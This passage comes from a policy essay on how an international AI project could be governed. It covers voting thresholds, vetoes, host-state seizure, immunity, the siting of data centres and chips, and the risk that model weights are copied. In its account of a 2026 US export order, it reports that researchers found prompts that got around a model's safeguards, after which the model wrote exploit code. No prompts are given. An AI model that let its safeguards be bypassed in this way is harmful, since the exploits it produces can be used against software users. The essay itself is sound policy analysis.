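Once companies own 22%, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. The draft invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars, most of which are American. The United States would also have two-thirds on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%, unless the treaty counts unsold shares in the total. It would still need five allies under the founders' test, but none under the draft treaty as written. The project would make some of its most important decisions in that early period, such as choosing a company and setting the model's values.

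A treaty could fix this fairly easily by stating the thresholds as fractions of all equity, including unsold and non-voting equity. Decisions would be harder to pass, but a rival should still ask for the change.

### Small print that decides who is in charge

A rival's lawyers would probably examine the amendment clause first. Amendments count as major decisions, so the same two-thirds majority that can deploy a model can rewrite the treaty. The nine founders could lawfully abolish every protection that persuaded China to join, even if every other member voted against them. Intelsat's 1964 operating agreement gave its signatories a little more protection. An amendment needed the committee's recommendation under the 12.5% rule, then approval by two-thirds of the signatories, each with one vote. No amendment could impose a new financial obligation on a signatory without its consent. An AI charter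 could protect other rights in the same way, by requiring a member's consent to any amendment that would take away its inspectors, keys or votes.

Forethought's list of major decisions also doesn't mention the budget, the choice of director, the timing of training runs, or permission for members to train large models of their own. On a literal reading, the American majority could approve an American run above the 10^27 limit and refuse a Chinese one, although the treaty would require oversight to check that the new model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The project can also change the limit, apparently by ordinary vote.

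Someone has to decide whether a question is procedural or substantive when members disagree. On Intelsat's permanent board, the chairman decided, but two-thirds of the governors present could overrule him, with each governor casting one vote. If an ordinary majority settles these disputes in an AI project, the United States chooses which decisions it may make alone.

### Ways to give a rival a real block

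A high voting threshold can give one country a veto even if the rules don't name that country. The IMF's Board of Governors usually decides by simple majority but needs 85% of the votes for some important matters. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block these decisions alone. China has 6.08%, and China, India, Russia and Brazil together have 13.5%, which is too little to block them.

The Banzhaf index does not show this difference. Petróczy calculates that with a 50% threshold the United States has 23.3% of the power and China 5.5%. At 85%, both have 2.9%, as do Japan and Germany. The scores are equal because the few coalitions that reach 85% include nearly all the large members, and many would fall short if any one of them left. Yet only the United States can block a decision alone at that threshold. A rival worried about capture should therefore check who can block alone before it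 considers average influence.

China has the equivalent position at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. The bank's founding articles require two-thirds of the governors and three-quarters of the votes for the biggest decisions, such as electing a president, raising capital or amending the articles. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block any of these decisions alone. Of the nine countries that Forethought would make founders of an international AI project, all except the United States and Japan joined the bank anyway. Middle powers seem willing to accept another state's veto over a development bank. The United States, China's main rival, stayed out, though it had other objections too.

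Neither institution gives a rival the power to block decisions alone, but an AI project could. At a two-thirds threshold, China would need more than a third of the votes, so with the United States at 52%, less than 15% would be left for everybody else. Raising the threshold for major decisions to 80% would reduce the share China needs to just over 20%, which it could buy under Forethought's plan. The founders might well prevent that by limiting how many shares China could buy.

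A more direct approach is a dual key, in which both rival powers must approve a decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council that would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The paper argues that a small council can adapt quickly because few governments have to approve a change. On the Banzhaf index of voting power, the United States and China would each have 50%, leaving no voting power for other countries.

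Their treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, however, and that makes vetoes far easier to live with. If the two governments disagree, the halt continues. In a project that is building AI, disagreement could leave a dangerous model running, so the charter would have to say what happens when nobody agrees. One sensible rule is to require both keys to start a large training run, deploy a model or release weights, and only one to pause. (The use of split keys to unlock the weights themselves is a separate, technical matter.)

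Separate chambers would bring in other countries. The members could sit in three groups, one around the United States, one around China and one of states close to neither, and a major decision would need a majority in each. A sponsor would gain nothing by recruiting allies, because they would all sit in its own chamber. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has had a similar system since 1994. Its council decides substantive matters by a two-thirds majority, provided that no chamber has a majority against. Negotiators designed these rules largely to satisfy Washington, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat. The United States has never joined, so even blocking power designed for a great power may not be enough to bring it in. Chambers would also harden the division into camps, and a country such as Kazakhstan would find it hard to choose one.

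### Deadlock when speed matters

An obvious objection to vetoes is that they would keep anything from getting done. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to decide quickly and warn against the slow consensus processes that have hampered some earlier ventures. They would let appointed managers run operations under the members' oversight. Forethought cites faster decisions as one reason to let the United States settle ordinary matters alone.

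Higher thresholds make agreement rarer. Petróczy finds that IMF members' voting power would match their vote shares most closely at a threshold of about 58%, but only 26% of all possible combinations of yes and no votes would then pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority. By the same crude count, a dual key, which gives two powers a veto each, would pass 25%. Forethought's rule for major decisions would pass about 14% in the example above, so it is more demanding by this measure. In practice, the dual key would almost certainly block more proposals than Forethought's rule, because Washington's allies often agree with it and Beijing often doesn't.

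The IMF is a discouraging example of how one member can hold up a decision. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes backed a 50% increase in members' quotas, the contributions that fund the institution (IMF, 2023). The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas consent in writing, and Congress has to approve American consent. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Congress had still not done so, despite support from Treasury Secretary Bessent and his predecessor, Janet Yellen. Some Republicans thought the deal favoured China because it promised to revisit the distribution of quotas later, although it left the existing shares and the American veto unchanged. The IMF has kept extending the deadline, most recently to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

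A legislature can use its own government's veto to block a decision that the government supports. An AI project that needed a vote in Congress for each major decision would be unworkable, so negotiators would have to settle in advance which decisions a government's delegate could make without legislative approval.

The harm from delay depends on the decision. Releasing model weights can't be undone, and waiting three months to do it loses only some revenue and perhaps some goodwill. But if a security repair waits three months, someone could steal the weights. This is a reason to require a rival's consent for only a short list of acts, and to leave daily work, security repairs and emergency pauses to managers. It is also a reason to set deadlines, as in Intelsat's 60-day rule, though a rival would insist that some vetoes never expire.

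A veto used in bad faith is a harder problem. A rival with a secret programme could block every training run in the joint project while it caught up, or the strongest member could do the same to protect its own companies. The one-key pause is particularly open to abuse. A charter could make each pause lapse after, say, 30 days unless the other side or a panel of neutral members renewed it, but if neither did, a rival with good reason to fear a model would lose its protection. Inspecting the members' own data centres would help more, since a state that can't develop AI in secret gains much less by stalling the joint project. The question of whether suspected violators should have a veto dates back to the failed 1946 talks on atomic energy, and no voting formula has settled it.

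For a project that has to include both powers, a narrow veto looks worth the delay. Without one, one power has to rely on the goodwill of a majority assembled by the other. American negotiators might reasonably object that letting China stop deployment gives it too much in return for its contribution. If that is their position, China is better off knowing it before closing its own programme.

### Control without votes

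Even a well-designed voting rule might not bind the strongest member on the issues it cares about most. The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations have both formal and informal rules. The formal rules give weaker states more say than their power would earn them. In return, those states tolerate informal practices that let the leading state override the formal rules when its vital interests are at stake. The leading state does this through private access to managers, control of the agenda and the threat to act outside the organisation. The bargain lasts as long as the leading state rarely intervenes.

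Stone's main evidence comes from IMF lending. American influence shows up mostly when a borrower matters to Washington and is in serious trouble, and such borrowers get easier terms. At other times the staff largely run the programmes. Vote counts would not reveal this pattern, because the IMF's Executive Board seldom votes formally.

Some of the pressure is public. In October 2026 Bessent told the IMF to speak up about non-market policies and exchange rates "or risk being sidelined", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He also called the planned end of World Bank lending to China "an important milestone", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). These statements show what Washington wants, but they are weak evidence of control, because any member may publish its opinions and the influence Stone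 describes mostly happens in private.

Some critics have suspected the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank of being under Chinese control. Its Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned in 2023, alleging that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. The bank denied this and its internal review found no evidence for it, but Canada froze its dealings with the bank. Accusations of informal control are very hard to disprove, and a rival government can act on them without proof.

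In an AI project, whoever manages the work would have the best opportunities to influence decisions. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, the manager was the Communications Satellite Corporation, an American company that also cast the American votes. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated the bids for large contracts. The other members could reject its proposals but depended on it for much of the information they needed to do so. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the model. The company's engineers would know what the model could do before any governor did, and they would write the papers on which the governors voted. The United States would also provide more than half the money, so it could get its way on many things by threatening to stop paying.

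If Stone is right, a charter with generous terms should not greatly reassure a rival. The strongest member may have accepted a small formal vote because it expects to get its way without relying on votes. The rival could use the terms to predict how the project will behave in quiet years, but it most fears what would happen in a crisis. Stone's bargain also depends on members dealing with each other repeatedly. A country that loses an argument at the IMF loses some money and can return for the next one. An override that gave one state sole use of a decisive AI system might leave the rival no later chance to recover, so it has little reason to tolerate even one.

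A formal veto would still be worth having, because a state that wanted control would have to break the treaty to get it, and the other members might notice and resist. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rival sees a 0.12 chance of capture through votes and amendments and a 0.08 chance of capture by pressure or force, for a total of 0.20. A perfect veto would remove the first risk and leave 0.08. That is below the 0.15 the rival would accept in the original worked example, but well above the 0.03 it would accept if it put the loss from capture at 490.

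## How a host state could take control of the project

A veto does not protect a rival from the state that hosts the project. A host state is any state where the project has offices, staff or data centres. It can use its laws, its police and, if necessary, its army against all of them, whatever the charter says about votes. This kind of capture is seizure, though much of it would involve no force.

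### From a licence to an occupation

The table lists the main routes from mildest to harshest. The times are rough estimates.

| Route | Who acts | Time needed | What the host gains | What others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement or access ban | A trade or security ministry | Hours | Control over who uses the model | Lost access, though the order itself may stay secret |
| Order to the contractor | A ministry, court or intelligence service | Hours to weeks | Priority use, changes to the system, perhaps a copy of the weights | Possibly nothing, if the contractor must keep quiet |
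| Pressure on staff | Intelligence officers, police, immigration or tax officials | Days to years | Insiders | Usually nothing |
| Emergency requisition | The head of government or a minister | A day, then months in court | Legal use of the data centre and its contents | A public decree |
| Physical occupation | Police or soldiers | Hours | The machines, and any weights the host can unlock | Almost everything |

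Covert methods may be worse for a rival than overt force. The rival would learn of an occupation within hours and could respond, perhaps by attacking the data centre. But if an engineer secretly copied the weights for the host's intelligence service, the project would carry on as before and the rival wouldn't know it had anything to respond to.

A host can often avoid confronting the project by giving orders to the company that runs its systems. That company also has to obey the government of the country where it is based, which may not be where the machines are. Both the United States and China, for example, have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of them, but those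 projects accounted for 48% of the total investment, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. The estimate is approximate because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects, but it suggests that a project could put its data centre in a neutral country and still have it run by a company that US officials could give orders to.

The host state could also pressure the project's staff, which takes less paperwork than a formal takeover. Officials can threaten to prosecute an engineer or revoke a relative's visa, or they can appeal to the engineer's patriotism. Such pressure is likely to work best on the host's own citizens, who expect to keep living there after the project ends.

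States have often requisitioned property in wartime. In August 1917 the United States requisitioned ships that American yards were building under contracts held by Norwegians, although Norway was neutral. A tribunal at The Hague awarded Norway nearly $12 million in October 1922. The owners therefore waited five years for compensation and lost the use of the ships during the war, when ships were worth most.

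A host state could take control by occupying the project's facilities, as Egypt did with the Suez Canal Company. On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced in a speech that he had nationalised the company, whose largest shareholder was the British government. As he spoke, his men occupied its offices. Most of the foreign pilots left that September, but Egypt kept the ships moving without them. A host that occupied an AI data centre might likewise keep a finished model running, since that takes far fewer experts than training one. It would have more trouble building the next model if the foreign engineers went home.

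### The order of 12 June 2026

The best recent evidence on the mildest route is the American order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The two share the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

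The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models worldwide.

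The law firm Mayer Brown examined the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either ground for an order like this one. It had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology, and in three published opinions it had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in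 Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to Bove, the partners included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other organisations, including foreign ones, could use Mythos.

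The shutdown therefore lasted less than three weeks, but the government also gained concessions from Anthropic. The company worked with officials to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised the government expanded early access to important new models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A rival might read that as the host state adjusting a model to suit itself. Anthropic's tests make the security case look weak, because every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

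Allied governments received no special treatment. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). It then had to raise the matter with the White House rather than the company (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and the United States refused (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada and Australia (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026).

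In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis disputes the claim by many European politicians that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at them. He argues that the government seems to have wanted the models offline for everyone, including Americans, but had no obvious legal power to order that. Emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency and a threat from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not withdrawing a product. Export controls were available immediately, and they apply to foreigners.

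Christakis is probably right about the motive, but his argument should worry the members of an international project, because the power that was easiest to use works against foreigners and most of the members would be foreign. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. A secure project would check the nationality of everyone it admitted, so it could carry out the same order by locking out foreign partners while American staff and officials kept the model. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' nationality.

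### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A second dispute arose when a developer refused the host government's terms. Anthropic had barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Both men did this on social media without citing any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*).

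The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. It had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in different courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down Anthropic's designation under the first statute as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with the company after calling it a danger, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

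Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, upholding the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The statute covers the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic denied having any remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon has to keep updating. The majority also excused the department for giving notice only after it had acted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about sabotage and deception, not about a contractor openly enforcing its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s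 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

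The majority's reasoning would also fit a neutral AI project. Such a project would keep control of its own model and would probably refuse to let any member use it for war, which is similar to the majority's reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. But Anthropic's penalty was losing a customer. The Pentagon did not take its weights or replace its managers, and neither did the Commerce Department in June.

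Anthropic is also a private American company, so these disputes can only suggest how the US government would treat an international body. A treaty organisation would have immunities, and interfering with it would mean breaking promises to other governments. But Anthropic had the support of American customers and investors, and a constitutional right to free speech that Judge Lin enforced. A body partly governed by China might have less support in Congress and face a less receptive court.

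Washington may not need to go much further than this. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the US government will tighten control in stages, first demanding information, then requiring permission, then drawing the companies into classified work. It expects outright nationalisation only after a crisis or if these steps fail. It also cites reports that the National Security Agency has been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, which would presumably alarm Beijing more than anything in the court papers.

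### What Beijing could do

An American government considering a project in Shanghai would have at least as much reason to worry. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the security services collect data, and forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. A defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. The authorities can also stop citizens from leaving the country on national security grounds, a power they could use to pressure any Chinese engineer at the project.

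The Cairo Review argues that Beijing rarely needs to seize a laboratory because it has many gentler tools, including cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, the allocation of compute, and Communist Party channels into companies. Beijing also has reason to avoid a takeover, which could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made the laboratory valuable.

That restraint protects Chinese companies better than it would protect a foreign partner. An official could ask a Chinese contractor for a copy of the weights without shutting anything down or frightening entrepreneurs. The contractor would probably comply and couldn't lawfully tell the other members. In the United States, Anthropic published a statement about the June order the same day, and a customer sued. American officials can impose secrecy too, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese court rejecting an appeal to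 national security by the country's leaders as baseless.

### What a host agreement can protect

International organisations usually deal with these dangers through a host agreement, a treaty with the state where they have their seat. CERN has had one with Switzerland since 1955. Such agreements typically make the premises inviolable, so the host's police may not enter without the consent of the organisation's head. They also protect the archives and exempt property from search, requisition and confiscation. The host can't prosecute staff for what they do in their official work. An AI project would want its treaty to classify model weights explicitly as archives, including any copies that contractors hold.

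The legal source of the project's immunity matters as much as its wording. Under the US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president can grant or withdraw an international organisation's immunities by executive order. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this law doesn't protect organisations from lawsuits over their commercial activities. Selling access to a model is a commercial activity. A separate treaty could promise more immunity, but if Congress later passed a conflicting statute, American courts would apply the statute.

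Courts sometimes try hard to avoid reading a national law as overriding a treaty. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations in New York, and the UN objected that this would break its headquarters agreement. In June 1988 a federal judge found that Congress had not clearly meant to override the treaty, and the mission stayed open. But the host government has prevailed at other times. Before the General Assembly of September 2025, Washington refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation, and Abbas had to speak by video.

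The Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks, has some of the strongest protection of any international body. Its 1930 charter makes its property and deposits immune from expropriation, requisition and seizure "in time of peace and in time of war". Switzerland granted the charter under a treaty with six other governments and can't amend it without their consent. An international AI project could copy this arrangement fairly directly, with the rival power among the governments that must consent before the host can amend the charter.

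When Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, the Czechoslovak central bank had gold on deposit with the Bank for International Settlements, which kept it at the Bank of England. Within days, Czech officials under German control were forced to sign an order that transferred about 23 tonnes of it to the German central bank. The British government told Parliament that the Bank for International Settlements' immunity prevented it from intervening. The immunity kept the British state away from the gold, as intended, but it gave no protection against an order signed under duress, and it stopped the one government that might have helped.

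### The Russian assets at Euroclear

Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for other institutions, is a harder test because the host and its allies badly wanted the property. The European Union banned transactions with Russia's central bank four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The ban trapped roughly €190 billion at Euroclear. International law generally shields a central bank's property from foreign courts. Whether it also forbids a government from freezing that property is disputed, but this did not delay the freeze.

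Taking the money outright proved much harder. In 2024 the EU began sending Ukraine the extraordinary profits that Euroclear earned on the frozen cash. In December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite, so members no longer had to renew it unanimously every six months. But that month its leaders failed to agree on using the assets themselves for a loan to Ukraine, and borrowed €90 billion instead. Belgium had resisted the plan because it feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation, and it wanted other governments to share the liability.

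A rival could take some comfort that the host still hadn't confiscated the principal almost four years into a major war on its continent. The host held back partly to protect its reputation as a safe place for money and partly because Russia could retaliate against Western property.

Belgium's restraint over confiscating frozen bonds is less reassuring for an AI project. Frozen bonds keep most of their value, but a rival shut out of a leading model for four years would lose what made access valuable. A host also cannot spend a bond and still preserve it for its owner, but it can copy model weights during a freeze, return the originals intact, and keep the copy. Restraint like Belgium's might therefore not protect the rival, because the host could take the model without confiscating anything.

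### Where immunity runs out

Most of what an AI project depends on, including its contractor, would lie outside its protected premises. In June the American government wrote to a company about that company's own product, and it could send the same letter to a contractor working for an international project. The project's archives would remain inviolable, but its engineers would have to wait for permission to open them. A treaty could give contractors immunity for this work, but the host would have to exempt some of its most powerful companies from its own security laws.

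Electricity is another weak point. The UN's headquarters agreement says that if public services fail, the American authorities will treat the UN's needs as being as important as those of essential federal agencies. That is enough for an office building, but a frontier data centre can use as much power as a large city. In a shortage or a crisis, the host could cut the supply without entering the site.

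The project's chips may be subject to the laws of a country that doesn't host it. A US rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 controls advanced American chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). It also requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. Several of those countries would otherwise be plausible neutral hosts. Even if one of them gave the project perfect immunity, the US government would still decide whether the project got replacement chips, at least while the best ones are American.

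Finally, host agreements usually give the host's own nationals less protection than foreign staff. Host nationals still face consequences at home for a mistake, and immunity for official acts doesn't cover an engineer's taxes, family or next job. Dispersing the data centres and locking the weights cryptographically would help with some of these gaps, since both make any one state's orders less useful.

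### Open Global Investment and the host's courts

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model called Open Global Investment, which would do without most of these treaty arrangements. Private companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. A rival that bought shares would have a financial stake in the project's success. The host government would regulate the companies closely, with safeguards to assure foreign shareholders that it couldn't simply take their property.

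The plan uses existing company law, governments don't have to pay for it, and the current owners of AI companies are much more likely to accept it than nationalisation. Wide ownership might also deter the host from confiscating the company. If American pension funds held the same shares as foreign governments, confiscation would hurt American pensioners too.

Bostrom describes the result as something like a dual veto, because a major step would need the support of both the company and the host government. That is more of a check than a government project would have, but a rival would hold neither veto. The host would also decide where regulation ends and expropriation begins. Bostrom accepts that it could tax the largest gains more heavily, but would consider the model broken if the rate approached 100%. The June order would not count as expropriation under most definitions, because Anthropic's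 shareholders kept all their shares. Washington can also block foreign purchases of American companies on national security grounds, so a Chinese state fund might not be able to buy a meaningful stake.

If the United States hosted the project, a rival might have some reason to trust its courts, because American judges have ruled against their own government on security matters. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them within eight weeks. Judge Lin also ruled against the government more recently, but her ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the appeals court that ruled the other way said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on national security. A foreign great power suing over the most important military technology of its time would get less sympathy from American judges than almost any other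 plaintiff. An American investor in a Chinese AI company would have even poorer prospects in China's courts.

The most likely remedy is money, which would do little to address a rival's main worry. In the acceptance test, compensation reduces L, the loss from capture. Suppose a court or tribunal would reliably award damages worth 5. With the earlier figures, L would fall from 90 to 85, and the highest chance of capture the rival would tolerate would rise from 0.150 to 0.158. To raise that limit much further, a court would have to return control of the model before the host had used or copied it. That could leave the court very little time, since the June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

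## Where the data centres and chips are placed

A treaty may not restrain a host state that badly wants the project's model. The designers could instead try to place the data centres so that the host would gain little by seizing them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946, written by advisers to the US State Department, developed this idea for nuclear plants. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and every plant able to turn it into bomb material.

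### The strategic balance of 1946

The advisers assumed that the Authority could not defend its plants, because any UN guard would be little more than a token against the host country's army. They therefore wanted the charter to include a plan to spread plants and stockpiles across nations in a "strategic balance". If a state seized the plants on its territory, other states would have similar ones on theirs.

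The plan also depended on other states having time to prepare after a seizure. The seizure would be obvious, and the seizing state would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where it could, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

The advisers acknowledged that, with Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos all in the United States, other countries could rely for protection only on America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. Those that feared the United States would feel safer only once the Authority ran similar plants inside their borders. This meant choosing host countries for security reasons first, even if another country needed the electricity more.

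### What changes when the product is a file

This reasoning applies fairly well to data centres, which are large, slow to build and hard to hide. Other members would quickly notice if soldiers occupied one. It applies badly to model weights, because a host can copy them in secret. A finished model is also ready to use, which makes it more like a stockpile of bombs than a plant for making them. The equivalent of keeping stocks small would be ensuring that no site ever holds weights its host can use, which depends more on encryption and keys than on where the site is.

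Even a clear warning helps only if the other states can catch up. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, expects leads in compute to reinforce themselves, because the country with the most chips can train the strongest models and run the most experiments on how to improve them. A seizure that put one state six months ahead might then leave it further ahead every year. But Egan also gives evidence that leads fade. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. If leads fade that quickly even at the frontier, other states would have something like the year to respond that the advisers counted on in 1946. A rival can't know in advance whether a lead will grow or fade, and it will probably plan for one that grows, because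 it would lose so much by wrongly expecting the lead to fade.

### Compute outside the project

The Authority would have owned every dangerous plant in the world, so spreading its sites evenly would have kept nations in balance. Spreading an AI project's sites evenly might not do the same, because others already own many data centres.

The October 2025 figures from Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 4.7 times as much compute as China. The ratio is safer to use than the totals, because the underlying dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Newer estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which rely on customs records, put the gap at roughly 7 to 1. They show that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applying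 those shares to Stanford HAI's (2026) world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents would give about 12.3 million in the United States and 1.7 million in China.

China's total is quite uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the total could be from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

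### Four layouts

Suppose a new project buys chips equal to 40% of the world's present compute, an invented figure. If each 1% of present compute is one point, the project has 40 points, and the United States starts with 72 of its own, China with 10 and everyone else with 18. The table assumes that the project trains at every site, that each site holds a full copy of the weights, and that every host keeps what is on its soil when the project breaks down.

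| Layout | Who could copy the weights | Project compute beyond a seizing host's reach | US and China after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site in the US | US | 0 | 112 and 10 |
| Half in the US, half among allies | US and each allied host | 20, if the US seizes its half | 92 and 10, with 20 in allied hands |
| Equal shares in the US and China | US and China | 20 | 92 and 30 |
| One site on neutral soil | The neutral host | 0 | 72 and 10, with 40 in the host's hands |

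A single American site fails the 1946 test completely, because no other country would have anything to respond with. If China led the project and hosted the only site, and the project broke down, China would have 50 points and the United States 72. The United States would still have more chips, but it might have lost the best model.

The second layout is the Intelsat for AGI plan. Forethought puts half the compute in the United States because this makes the plan attractive to Washington, and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in the other likely founding countries. Splitting the compute would give the allies some protection. After an American seizure, they would have at most 38 points, counting every chip outside the United States and China as theirs, against 92 for the United States. China hosts nothing in this plan, so its protection depends on the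 allies using their half against Washington. If they sided with Washington instead, China would face 112 points, the same number as with a single American site.

Equal shares, the option closest to what the advisers wanted in 1946, would cut the American advantage from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The United States would still be ahead because it owns so much more compute outside the project. To draw level, China would have to host 51 points, but the project has only 40. If the project had 100 points, China would need to host 81 of them. Congress would be very unlikely to pay for that, and American strategists recommend nearly the opposite. Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and would deny China any compute that gave it a meaningful military advantage. A siting plan could therefore create a balance only if the members also limited the compute they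 held outside the project.

Any balance would also go out of date quickly. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that continued and the project bought nothing more, after two years its 40 points would equal less than 4% of what the rest of the world had. A charter would therefore have to fix shares of future purchases.

### Why the weights are worth more than the buildings

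The same figures show what a state would want from a seizure. Suppose the project trains its best model in six months on all 40 points and, generously, that a cheating state knows the method and can divert all its own chips to repeat the training.

| What the state does | Time for the US to have the model | Time for China to have the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains it on its own compute | 3.3 months | 24 months |
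| Seizes a 20-point site, then retrains it | 2.6 months | 8 months |
| Copies the weights | Almost none | Almost none |

Seizing its half of the buildings would save the United States about three weeks. Copying the weights would save it more than three months, without force or publicity, and it could then run the model on 72 points of its own compute. A rival should therefore worry more about the weights being copied than about who controls the American site.

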